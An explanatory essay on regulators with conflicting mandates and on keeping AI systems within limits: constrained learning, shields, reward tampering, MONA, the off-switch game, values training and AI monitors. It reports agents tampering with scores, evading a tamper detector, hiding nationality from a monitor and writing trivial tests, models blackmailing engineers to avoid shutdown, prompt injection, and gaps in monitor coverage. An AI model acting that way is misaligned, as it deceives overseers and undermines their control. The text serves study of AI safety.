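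Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the ministry of economy, trade and industry, which also promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. In August 2011 the government announced that it would move nuclear safety to the environment ministry, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority took over in September 2012. An investigation for Japan's parliament blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner.

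### The goal that is harder to count

A dual mandate alone does not explain why an agency would neglect safety rather than promotion. The legal scholar Eric Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, predicts that agencies will do worst on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more easily measured ones. Few people can tell when an agency has done well on a hard-to-measure goal, so success brings little reward. This applies the reasoning about bonuses for teachers and builders to a whole agency. At the MMS, safety was harder to measure than revenue, which could be reported in dollars, because nobody could count the blowouts its inspectors had prevented.

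The history of oil revenue suggests that measurability is only part of the explanation. Before 1982, the US Geological Survey collected the government's royalties from oil companies. A commission found that missed payments and stolen oil were costing the government several hundred million dollars a year. Money is easy to count, but the agency's scientists had little interest in accounting. However, unpaid royalties are harder to count than paid ones, so this isn't a clear exception to Biber's prediction.

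### A test on 144 agencies

Three famous failures aren't enough to show whether dual mandates usually cause trouble, so Carrigan looked for a broader pattern in scores that the White House budget office gave to 1,062 federal programmes between 2002 and 2008. He took the part of each score that rates, from 0 to 100, how well the programme achieved its goals, and averaged these ratings for each of 144 agencies.

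In Carrigan's 2012 dissertation, which became the book, the 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work had an average score of 47.9. The 11 that only regulated averaged 63.3, and the 95 that did no regulation averaged 56.2. Agencies with combined roles still scored about 9.5 points lower than the others after he adjusted for funding and differences between government departments.

The poor performance of agencies that combine regulation with other work supports splitting them, but the scores don't support the usual explanation that they sacrifice regulation to that other work. Their regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and their other programmes 48.2, whereas the regulatory programmes should have scored lower if that explanation were right. Carrigan finds that confusion about goals explains part of the poor performance. In a staff survey, 29% of employees at the agencies with combined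 roles strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32% at the others.

His later study, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), finds that agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because they are more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or companies. This fits the MMS, which sold leases to the companies it inspected. An agency that inspects mines and gives grants to schools would face less of this conflict.

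The scores have weaknesses. The budget office was part of George W. Bush's administration, and agencies with a more conservative reputation scored higher. Carrigan adjusts for this in some of his comparisons and gets similar results. Only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate, so their average is uncertain. An agency can also meet its goals by setting easy ones, and meeting them does not prove that it prevented accidents. Governments may also combine roles where the work is already complicated, in which case splitting the agency would not remove the difficulty.

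### Did collecting revenue make the oil regulator lax?

Carrigan's history of the MMS casts doubt on the claim that collecting revenue made it neglect safety. The revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado and the offshore staff mainly in Louisiana. They had different skills, and their computer systems were not fully linked. If the agency had sacrificed safety for revenue, it should at least have collected revenue well. But from 1986 to 2009, Congress's auditors wrote 34 reports mainly about its revenue work and only seven mainly about its offshore work.

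Critics also objected that the offshore division could keep some of the rent it charged oil companies. But Congress fixed in advance how much the division could keep, and the rent came from leases that were not yet producing oil, so approving drilling would eventually end it. If anything, the arrangement gave the division a slight reason to be strict.

The conflict between leasing and safety is more plausible, because one division did both. Carrigan leaves open whether the division neglected safety, but argues that the pressure to expand drilling came from outside the agency. A 1995 law encouraged drilling in deep water before the technology to do it safely was available, and a 2006 law ordered the agency to offer more than eight million acres for lease within a year. Safety regulation was a main subject of more than 20 congressional hearings in the agency's first 13 years, but only one in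 the next 15. Carrigan doubts that a separate safety agency would have behaved very differently, since the same Congress would have written its laws and set its budget.

This is a good reason not to expect too much from the break-up, but it doesn't show that the break-up was a mistake. Carrigan himself suggests that politicians may find it easier to steer an agency with several purposes. They can quietly favour leasing over inspection within a single agency's budget, but cutting a separate safety agency's budget is harder to hide.

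Splitting the agency would also do little about some of the closeness between regulators and the industry. Interior's inspector general found that staff at one Louisiana office had accepted meals and hunting and fishing trips from oil companies. Many inspectors had worked on the same platforms and grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected. A new safety agency would probably have to hire people with similar backgrounds, because few others understand drilling.

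### What a split can lose

Before 1982, the US government divided this work between one agency that sold offshore leases and another that supervised the companies that bought them. A House committee blamed the division for "neglect, duplication, and turf wars" and supported creating the MMS to combine the work.

Tasks can depend on one another even when their goals conflict. A study of the seabed may help officials decide which areas to lease and what precautions a driller needs to take. Because of this overlap, Interior took until late 2011 to separate leasing from safety, though it had separated the revenue office within months in 2010. Interior warned in its plan that the two new bureaus would still need to coordinate closely.

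Carrigan develops the argument mathematically in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017). In his model, politicians divide resources between two goals before they know how hard each will be to achieve. A combined agency can move resources later, when it knows more, but may misjudge which goal the politicians care about most. Suppose a hurricane damages dozens of platforms while interest in new leases is low. A combined agency can send its leasing engineers to inspect platforms, while separate agencies would each have only their own staff. If both workloads rose together, no staff would be free to move, and combining the agencies would bring less benefit.

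A combined agency can reassign staff, which helps after a hurricane but is dangerous during a drilling boom, when it can move inspectors to leasing. The case for combining is therefore strongest where politicians really want the industry both promoted and policed.

A government can also separate roles within one agency. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics argued that the Federal Reserve might go easy on struggling banks to hide its mistakes in setting interest rates. Its defenders replied that supervising banks gave it information it needed to set those rates. Congress let the Federal Reserve keep supervising banks but created a vice chair for supervision. Congress also moved consumer protection to a new bureau, which was formally part of the Federal Reserve but did not answer to its board.

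### A regulator with nothing to gain

In the earlier example of the factory by the river, a regulator who counted only the harm downstream would ban production. Some critics think separating safety from promotion has pushed the NRC in that direction. The NRC gets little credit when a reactor runs safely for decades, but it would be heavily blamed for an accident.

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to change its mission to include regulating efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. President Trump's May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, went further. It requires the NRC's mission to include "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety" and sets a goal of quadrupling US nuclear capacity by 2050.

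Trump's main evidence in the order is how few reactors the country has built. Between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed. The NRC has authorised far fewer since then, and only two of those have entered commercial operation. The order blames slow reviews on the NRC's hourly charges to developers. Credit rating agencies became lenient because the clients who paid them could go elsewhere, but a reactor developer cannot choose another regulator.

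The order also criticises the NRC's *linear no-threshold* model, which assumes that any dose of radiation does harm in proportion to its size. On this model, giving 1,000 people one unit each causes as many cancers as giving ten people 100 units each. Every reduction in dose therefore does some good, so there is no obvious point at which regulators should stop requiring lower doses. The order tells the NRC to consider fixed limits, which would be easier for companies to plan around.

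The best argument for giving one agency both jobs is that refusing to license a reactor can also lead to deaths. If a coal plant runs in its place, the pollution may kill people, but nobody will count those deaths against the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A regulator has to consider such harms to set a sensible limit.

Critics can reply that the count of reactors is weak evidence of excessive strictness. By the order's own account, the NRC has authorised reactors that never entered service. In South Carolina, for example, two utilities abandoned a pair of licensed reactors in 2017 after costs soared. Regulation may have contributed to those costs, but so did problems with design and construction. Any harm from very small doses of radiation is hard to detect among ordinary cancers, so it is hard to prove either the linear model or the safety of a particular dose.

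Asking a regulator to weigh benefits is different from making it responsible for growth. The ADVANCE Act is closer to asking the NRC to weigh benefits, and would give it a reason to drop costly rules that protect nobody. The order is closer to the old dual mandate, because it combines a duty to facilitate nuclear power with a national target for building it. The president has had greater power to fire regulators since *Trump v. Slaughter*, which adds to the pressure on the NRC.

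### The new nuclear rules

The order gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish revising its rules. By the end of September it had begun several dozen rulemakings, according to *A 'wholesale revision' of US nuclear rules is on the table* (Martucci, 2026). One proposal would reduce reporting of non-emergency events, allow more flexible control-room staffing and change earthquake requirements. In October the NRC finalised a rule to settle most disputed licensing hearings in about a year, and the simplest in about six months, Newsroom America reports.

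The order also calls for a final decision on any new reactor within 18 months. A deadline protects developers from a regulator that delays because it has nothing to gain from deciding. But it could also give developers more real authority, if officials who run out of time approve designs they don't fully understand. That risk is lower if the NRC feels free to refuse an application when its questions remain unanswered. The order's requirement that a "reasonably diligent applicant" be able to get through the process successfully in time suggests that the NRC may not feel free to refuse.

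The order also told the NRC not to revisit risks that the Department of Energy or the military had addressed in reactors they had already tested. This would have made the regulator rely on safety findings from a department that also promotes nuclear power, partly undoing the split of 1974. A companion order told agencies to avoid environmental reviews of such reactors wherever possible, according to Legal Planet's sceptical commentary *Trump Goes Nuclear* (2025).

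The final rule is more cautious. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that developers may use the departments' test data, but must show that they meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one. The NRC will still evaluate safety independently. Using existing data saves time, and the NRC can still reach its own judgement as long as it has the staff to examine that data properly.

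In September 2026 a House committee also voted unanimously for six reform bills, which cover hearings, staffing, independent technical review and other matters. Finan (2026), in *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill*, argues that such reforms will last only if they make the NRC more efficient while preserving safety oversight and public confidence.

In November the NRC announced that it would narrow the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, its independent panel of safety experts. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on new designs and other issues that matter most for safety. Its chairman supports the change, and experts' time is limited. But familiar problems can be dangerous too, as the shuttle's foam strikes were, so the committee will need the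 freedom to investigate problems the NRC's staff consider routine.

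## How can a learning system be kept from changing its own limits?

Regulators and safety offices restrain people, who can read a rule and understand what it forbids. Many AI systems learn from numerical scores, so their developers have to build a limit into the scoring or into the machinery around the system. In *reinforcement learning*, an AI system called an agent tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, for the results. The training program then makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. After many rounds, the agent's *policy*, its way of choosing actions, earns a high total reward.

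### Why a fine is not a limit

The simplest way to discourage an action is to subtract points for it, but this works only if the penalty is larger than the gain. If a violation earns 12 points and the penalty is 10, the agent gains 2 points by violating, and training makes violations more common. Similarly, a sales team whose commission is docked for bad debts still gains from a risky sale if the commission exceeds the deduction. A penalty of 13 would work in this example, but the developer would have to know beforehand how much every violation could earn.

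Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues encountered this problem at a simulated crossroads in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The agent chooses between a safe road and one that gives more reward but risks slipping into danger, then follows that road for 100 steps. Despite a strong penalty for slipping, the agent learned a policy that ended in danger 40.1% of the time, because the rewards came more often than the penalties.

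Constrained learning fixes the acceptable amount of violation and lets the fine adjust. The agent receives a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The problem is then to

maximise *J_R* subject to *J_C* ≤ *d*,

where *J_R* is the expected total reward, *J_C* is the expected total cost and *d* is a budget chosen by the developer. During training the agent maximises *J_R* − *λJ_C*, so the multiplier *λ* acts as the fine for each unit of cost. The training program raises *λ* while *J_C* is above *d*, and lowers it (though never below zero) while *J_C* is below *d*.

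Suppose the budget is one violation in 20 rounds, so *d* = 0.05, and *λ* starts at 10. After each round the program adds that round's cost, minus 0.05, to *λ*. The agent violates in the first round for a gain of 2, and *λ* rises to 10.95. It violates again for a gain of 1.05 and once more for a gain of 0.10, which takes *λ* to 12.85. A fourth violation would lose 0.85, so the agent stops. *λ* then falls by 0.05 a round until it drops below 12, when the agent violates once and *λ* jumps again. From then on the agent violates once every 20 rounds, as the budget allows, and *λ* stays near 12, the shadow price of the limit.

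Real agents adjust more slowly than this, but the example shows the main advantage, which is that the developer never needed to know that a violation earns 12. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robots, uses an adjustable multiplier for a similar reason. Under a fixed penalty, behaviour that breaks the budget can still score higher overall if it earns enough reward.

However, the limit holds only on average. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a budget for expected cost does not make each run safe. One violation in 20 may be tolerable if it is a clumsy answer, but not if it is a collision. If *d* were zero, *λ* in the example would never fall, and the violations would stop for good. But if every useful action carried a small risk, *λ* would keep rising until the agent did nothing.

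### Two scores for one chatbot

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and training steers the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Sometimes the more helpful answer is also the more harmful one, such as a thorough reply to someone who asks how to become a serial killer, and the rater must still choose between it and a refusal.

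In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had raters rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and mark each answer as safe or unsafe. They used the helpfulness rankings to train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety marks to train a *cost model*, which scores harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below. They then trained the chatbot to maximise reward while keeping cost within a limit, using an adjustable weight on cost, *λ*.

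The researchers wanted to require that no answer have a harm score above zero. Reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee that for every possible answer, so they limited the average score, which is a much weaker rule. For example, nine answers that score −1 and one that scores +8 average −0.1, even though the last one is very harmful.

Over three rounds of training, the share of answers that raters marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also found the answers more helpful. The constrained method may not account for all of the improvement, because the researchers also wrote new hostile prompts for the second and third rounds. Their comparison with fixed penalties tests the method better. They tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The highest and lowest improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights did worse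 than the adjustable *λ*.

Asking separate questions also made the raters more consistent. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

Safe RLHF scores helpfulness and harmlessness separately, but the same raters labelled both for the same developers. The chatbot cannot change how either score is computed. However, a company that wanted a more popular chatbot could loosen the limit on harm as easily as it could change the reward for helpfulness.

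Later methods try to strengthen the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a final safety test on data held back from training, and only a model that passes with high confidence goes into use. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other successors: RAD (2026), which constrains the whole distribution of costs where Safe RLHF constrains the average, and SafeDPO (2025), which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the chatbot's training alone and balances reward against cost as the chatbot writes.

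A chatbot can stay within any limit on harm by refusing to answer. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) therefore sets two budgets, one for harmful help and one for refusals, each with its own multiplier. The scorer assesses only the answer, not whether the request was harmful, because scorers tend to label harmless requests as harmful, which would push the model towards refusing everything.

Both budgets apply to the rates the scorer measures on the training prompts, so a harmful answer that the scorer misses counts little towards them. Such mistakes can be common. In the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost model's classifications differed from the human safety labels on about one test answer in seven.

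### Blocking the action

A *shield* blocks a forbidden action before the agent takes it, whereas a penalty teaches the agent to avoid violations only after it has committed some. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) shows how to build a shield from a safety rule written in formal logic and a simplified model of the agent's surroundings. The shield either gives the agent a list of permitted actions or replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one. It works much like the parent process in OpenSSH, which checks each request against a list. A shield does not depend on how the agent learns, so a developer can retrain the agent without changing the limit.

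Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, tested shields on a simulated car that had to reach a goal without driving into pedestrians or a military zone. They wrote the safety rules by hand. On the larger of two maps, a shield that checked one move at a time allowed few violations, but the car never learned to reach the goal. (An unshielded car that chose one move at a time never learned to either.)

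The researchers' own shield rates whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction, and learns from experience how likely each one is to stay within the rules. On the larger map, it cut violations by 83% compared with a constrained learner that used a multiplier, and the car still found the best safe route. When the shield learned its ratings before the car began training, there were almost no violations. But the researchers assumed that the rules were correct and the sensors were perfect, and developers cannot assume either in practice.

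Brorholt's team measured how much reward an agent can lose when a shield restricts its actions. Their shield normally permits an action only if the agent can then keep the chance of danger over the next 100 steps to 5% or less. They tested it at the crossroads and in a task where the agent earns rewards near a gravity well that may drag it in.

| Task | Shield | Reward | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
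| Crossroads | None | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| Crossroads | Looks 75 steps ahead | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| Crossroads | Looks 100 steps ahead | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity well | None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Gravity well | Estimates the risks from experience | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Gravity well | Knows the exact risks | 19.86 | 4.5% |

At the crossroads, staying safe reduced the reward by nearly half, and a shield that looked only 75 steps ahead made no difference. At the gravity well, the two shields were about equally safe, but the one that had to estimate the risks left the agent with less than half the reward. An outsider who sets a factory's limit without knowing the river causes a similar loss.

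A shield that learns from experience also depends partly on the agent it restrains, because the agent's choices determine what data the shield gets. In a simulated aircraft, the agent often visited profitable states, which made them look safer than states it had rarely tried. As a result, it flew with slightly more risk than it did under a shield that knew the exact probabilities. Brorholt and colleagues also let the agent take a random action 5% of the time, even one the shield would block, because an overcautious shield might otherwise never get the data needed to correct it.

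Shields do not always reduce the reward an agent earns. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent on a slippery grid with lava earned high rewards early in training when it had a shield. Without one, it also reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava.

Shields work best for limits that someone can state exactly, such as "do not enter this square". A harmful answer is much harder to define formally, so a chatbot's limit usually depends on a learned score.

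### When the agent can reach the meter

The methods so far assume that the agent cannot interfere with the measurements. But a sales team that cannot raise a builder's cap may still be able to record a payment that never arrived. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the function that calculates the reward from tampering with the information that function uses.

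The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses a small grid world to illustrate tampering with the reward function. Standing on one tile switches a setting of the reward function between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises the reward it observes may have a reason to go to that tile, although its designer wants it to stay away.

Everitt and colleagues use cause-and-effect diagrams to find designs in which the agent gains nothing by tampering. One design trains the agent inside a learned simulation, where nothing it does can affect the real scoring system.

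*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tests another design, decoupled approval, in a simulated room where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks recorded the agent's score, so the agent could change the score by pushing a block. An ordinary agent tampered in 78% of episodes and collected apples worth 1.0 on average. An agent that learned from a score it could not reach collected apples worth 14.8.

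The researchers first tried to punish tampering. They trained a detector that caught every case of tampering by an ordinary agent it had not seen. They trained a new agent that lost points when the detector indicated possible tampering, and a strong indication ended the episode. This agent learned to get past the detector by moving each block a little at a time, and tampered in 84% of episodes.

Decoupled approval does not need to detect tampering. The agent picks two actions independently, performs one and asks a supervisor to rate the other. The rating accounts for long-term consequences, so training can use it alone and ignore all later scores.

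Suppose the supervisor rates working 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives next. In ordinary training, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so the agent learns to tamper. Now suppose an agent with decoupled approval tampers half the time. Tampering then adds an average of 5 to the score of whichever action the agent asks about, so working scores 6, tampering scores 5, and the agent learns to work.

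In the apple task, the better of two versions tampered in 6% of episodes and collected 13.7. The agent with the unreachable score also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, though it had nothing to gain. When the agent instead asked for a rating of the action it was performing, it tampered in 18% of episodes. Much of the improvement over the ordinary agent therefore came from using ratings and ignoring later scores, even without decoupling.

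The supervisor in this experiment was a program trained on the true rewards, so its ratings were unusually good. Uesato and colleagues also assume that tampering changes every rating by the same amount. If an agent could persuade its supervisor that tampering was a good idea, it would raise only the rating for tampering, and the guarantee would not apply.

### Tricks that take several steps

An agent can also set up a trick early and benefit from it later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this with *MONA*, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, while MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be. The overseer must make this forecast without seeing what the action led to.

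In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned rewards for writing correct tests, however little they covered, and for a program that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write trivial tests, so it earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. With MONA, the model earned lower rewards in training, and its programs did much better on the withheld tests.

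Suppose a system gets 1 point for writing tests, whether they are easy or thorough, and then gets 1 point for the program if the tests are easy but only 0.6 if they are thorough. Ordinary training credits easy tests with 2 points and thorough tests with 1.6. MONA leaves out the later points, so even a small bonus from an overseer who prefers thorough tests makes thorough tests the better choice.

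The same pattern appeared in two other experiments. In one, ordinary training taught a model that reviewed loan applications to encode applicants' nationality so that a monitor would miss it. In the other, it taught an agent in a grid world to block a camera so that the agent could score twice. MONA prevented both behaviors.

MONA does not prevent single-step tricks, such as flattering the user, and an agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. MONA can also reduce performance. In AlphaGo's Go match against Lee Sedol, one of its moves looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably have given that move a low rating. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because the harm those systems could do was limited. They designed it for future systems whose plans people may not understand.

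### Would a robot leave its off switch alone?

An agent may also gain by stopping people from turning it off, since it cannot finish a task once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. It aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

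Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows whether the action is good, letting the human decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the human allows a good action and stops a bad one, so the robot does best to leave the switch working.

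If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *q*, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *q*) − 0.4 × 20 × *q* = 6 − 14*q*.

This is better than switching off only while *q* is below 3/7, or about 0.43.

When a robot is more confident that an action is good, a much lower rate of human error makes bypassing the human the better choice. If the robot assigns a 95% probability to the action being good, acting at once is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*q*, where *q* is the human's error rate. Bypassing the human is then better once *q* exceeds about 9.5%. At 99% confidence, that threshold falls to about 2%.

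A robot is sometimes right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. Bypassing the human is dangerous when the robot is confident but wrong. Their model is more favorable to the human than one with a constant *q*, because it assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of robot beliefs and human errors. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon find in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) that a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

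The switch in this game is more like a second opinion than a limit, because the robot defers only while the human's judgement adds something to its own. A limit would have to hold even when the robot's own estimate favoured ignoring it. The argument also applies only to a robot whose objective is the human's benefit. An agent rewarded only for apples gains nothing by waiting for permission, because the human's decision gives it no information about where the apples are.

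### Teaching limits as values

Some argue instead that developers should train limits into a system as its own values. An external shield covers only what its designers foresaw, and a capable system may find a way around it. A system that has learned why blackmail is wrong might behave well in situations nobody anticipated, and would have less reason to remove its limits.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has written a "constitution" describing how Claude should behave. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of teaching it to Claude. They wanted to correct a fault in earlier models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down.

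The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI system resisting similar temptations. Misconduct across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%. A larger set of these examples, about 85 million tokens (pieces of words), reduced it to about 1%. The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. These worked equally well with only 3 million tokens, although they looked much less like the tests.

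In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Under this approach, Anthropic writes the constitution that sets the model's limits, rather than the model itself, but Claude helps interpret it. For the advice conversations, Claude rewrote each draft answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. The misconduct rate was about 1% with this step and 19% without it. If Claude misread the constitution, the error could enter the training data.

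OpenAI had less success with a related method. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, its researchers trained a model on documents about AI systems that behave badly. The model behaved worse in similar situations, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents showed good or bad behaviour. The two companies used different models and documents, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

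Poor generalisation is especially dangerous when the tests resemble the training. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like those in a test reduced misconduct on that test but not in separate automated audits. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios imitating the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios. A developer relying only on the blackmail test might have concluded that Sonnet 4.5 no longer needed an outside limit.

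## How is one AI model used to check another?

Training does not guarantee that a model will stay within its limits, so AI developers also add checks, many of which are AI models themselves. A *critic model* judges another model's work or proposed action. A *monitor model* watches another model's behaviour for violations.

Computer security has an older standard for this kind of check. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a *reference monitor*, the part of a computer system that decides whether a program may use a particular file, device or area of memory. The monitor must check every request, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The memory register that Saltzer and Schroeder describe comes close to meeting all three requirements.

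No large language model meets the third requirement. Such a model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can analyze them to prove that it will never approve the theft of a password. Developers can only measure how often it makes mistakes. They use models as checkers anyway because a rule simple enough to verify cannot determine whether the user wanted a folder deleted.

### Critics that comment

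In June 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. When the mistakes were naturally occurring, human judges preferred CriticGPT's criticism to that of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. However, CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that OpenAI uses every day. This reviewer can read a project's whole codebase and run the code, whereas most earlier attempts gave the model little more than the changed lines. In human evaluations, GPT-5 found many important bugs from the changed lines alone but also raised many false alarms. Access to the codebase and the ability to run code, together with special training, reduced the false alarms.

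OpenAI let the reviewer miss some bugs so that programmers would not learn to ignore it. A comment is worth making if the time it is expected to save exceeds the time needed to check it plus the expected time lost to a false alarm. Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and a wrong one wastes another 20 by distracting the programmer. If *p* is the chance that the comment is right, its value in minutes is 60*p* − 10 − 20(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 37.5%. If a correct comment would save 600 minutes, the threshold falls to about 5%, so the reviewer should mention possible severe bugs even when it is probably wrong.

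Programmers change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate is only a rough measure of the reviewer's accuracy, since people can ignore good advice or follow bad advice. It was 46% for code written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% for code written by people. The reviewer and Codex use the same model, so they may make the same mistakes.

The reviewer examines every proposed change to OpenAI's own code, but the programmer still decides what to do about each comment.

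### Checkers that can refuse

Agents that browse the web or write software can delete files, spend money and send data to strangers. They may try to finish a task by means the user would not approve of. They are also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which someone plants text in a web page or file and the agent treats it as an instruction.

Google's browsing agent for Chrome has to read web pages to plan its next step. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which reviews each planned action before the browser carries it out. The critic receives only basic facts about the action and no raw web content, so text planted on a page cannot reach it directly. If the user asked for a T-shirt and the agent tries to send an email, the critic can veto the email. The agent then makes a new plan, or returns control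 to the user after repeated failures.

Google supplements the critic with simpler checks. The agent must ask the user before it visits any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and it has no direct access to saved passwords. People can verify a list much more easily than they can verify the critic.

Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted environment in which it can read files, run local commands and edit one project. It needs approval to use the network or change files elsewhere. A person used to give that approval, but since April 2026 a second Codex agent can do it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that training an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat approval as just another obstacle. The decision therefore goes to a separate agent whose only job is to judge the request.

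In an illustration of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and receive no review. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stops to ask the user after the other three.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that reads the user's messages and the agent's visible messages, commands and command results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, stop the agent. A user can override a refusal for one retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can refuse it again if the policy does not let users waive that rule. A company can write part of the policy, and its version takes precedence over an employee's, so the employee who wants the job finished does not have final authority over its limits.

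Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar arrangement called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three groups of actions. Reading and searching need no review, and edits inside the project folder don't either, because the user can inspect them later. For almost everything else, a language model called the classifier decides whether to allow or block the action. It first gives a quick answer that leans towards blocking. If that answer is to block, it reasons through the action again before deciding.

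The classifier has more than 20 default rules against actions such as irreversible deletion and sending internal data outside. One rule stops the agent from changing its own permissions. Users can also weaken the check by approving broad permission rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 43% of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had approved rules that in practice allowed almost any command. Auto mode suspends these broad permissions because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

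The classifiers that guard Claude's conversations detect people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so they restrain the user as well as the model. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples based on a written list of what is allowed and forbidden. Anthropic calls this list a constitution, but it is separate from the document that describes Claude's character.

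The first version of Constitutional Classifiers judged requests and replies separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a replacement that reads them together, since a reply may look harmless without the question. A detector that needs very little computation screens all traffic using the numbers Claude computes while it writes. It sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which can block the reply. According to Anthropic, the new system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

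Monitoring everything an agent does can still take a lot of computing power. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, reports that OpenAI uses significant computing power to monitor all work in which outside users' copies of its GPT-6 Astra model use tools.

Chrome's critic checks every proposed action and the conversation classifiers check every exchange, so they come closest to Anderson's first requirement. The reviewers for Codex and Claude Code skip most routine work. That is reasonable in Codex, where the sandbox still restricts whatever the reviewer skips. It is riskier in Claude Code if an edit to a project file can have effects outside the project. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions, many of them file edits that never reached the classifier. The test used 128 deliberately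 ambiguous scenarios, so 81% is not an estimate for ordinary use, but the result shows why coverage matters as well as the classifier's accuracy.

### Why the agent doesn't get to argue its case

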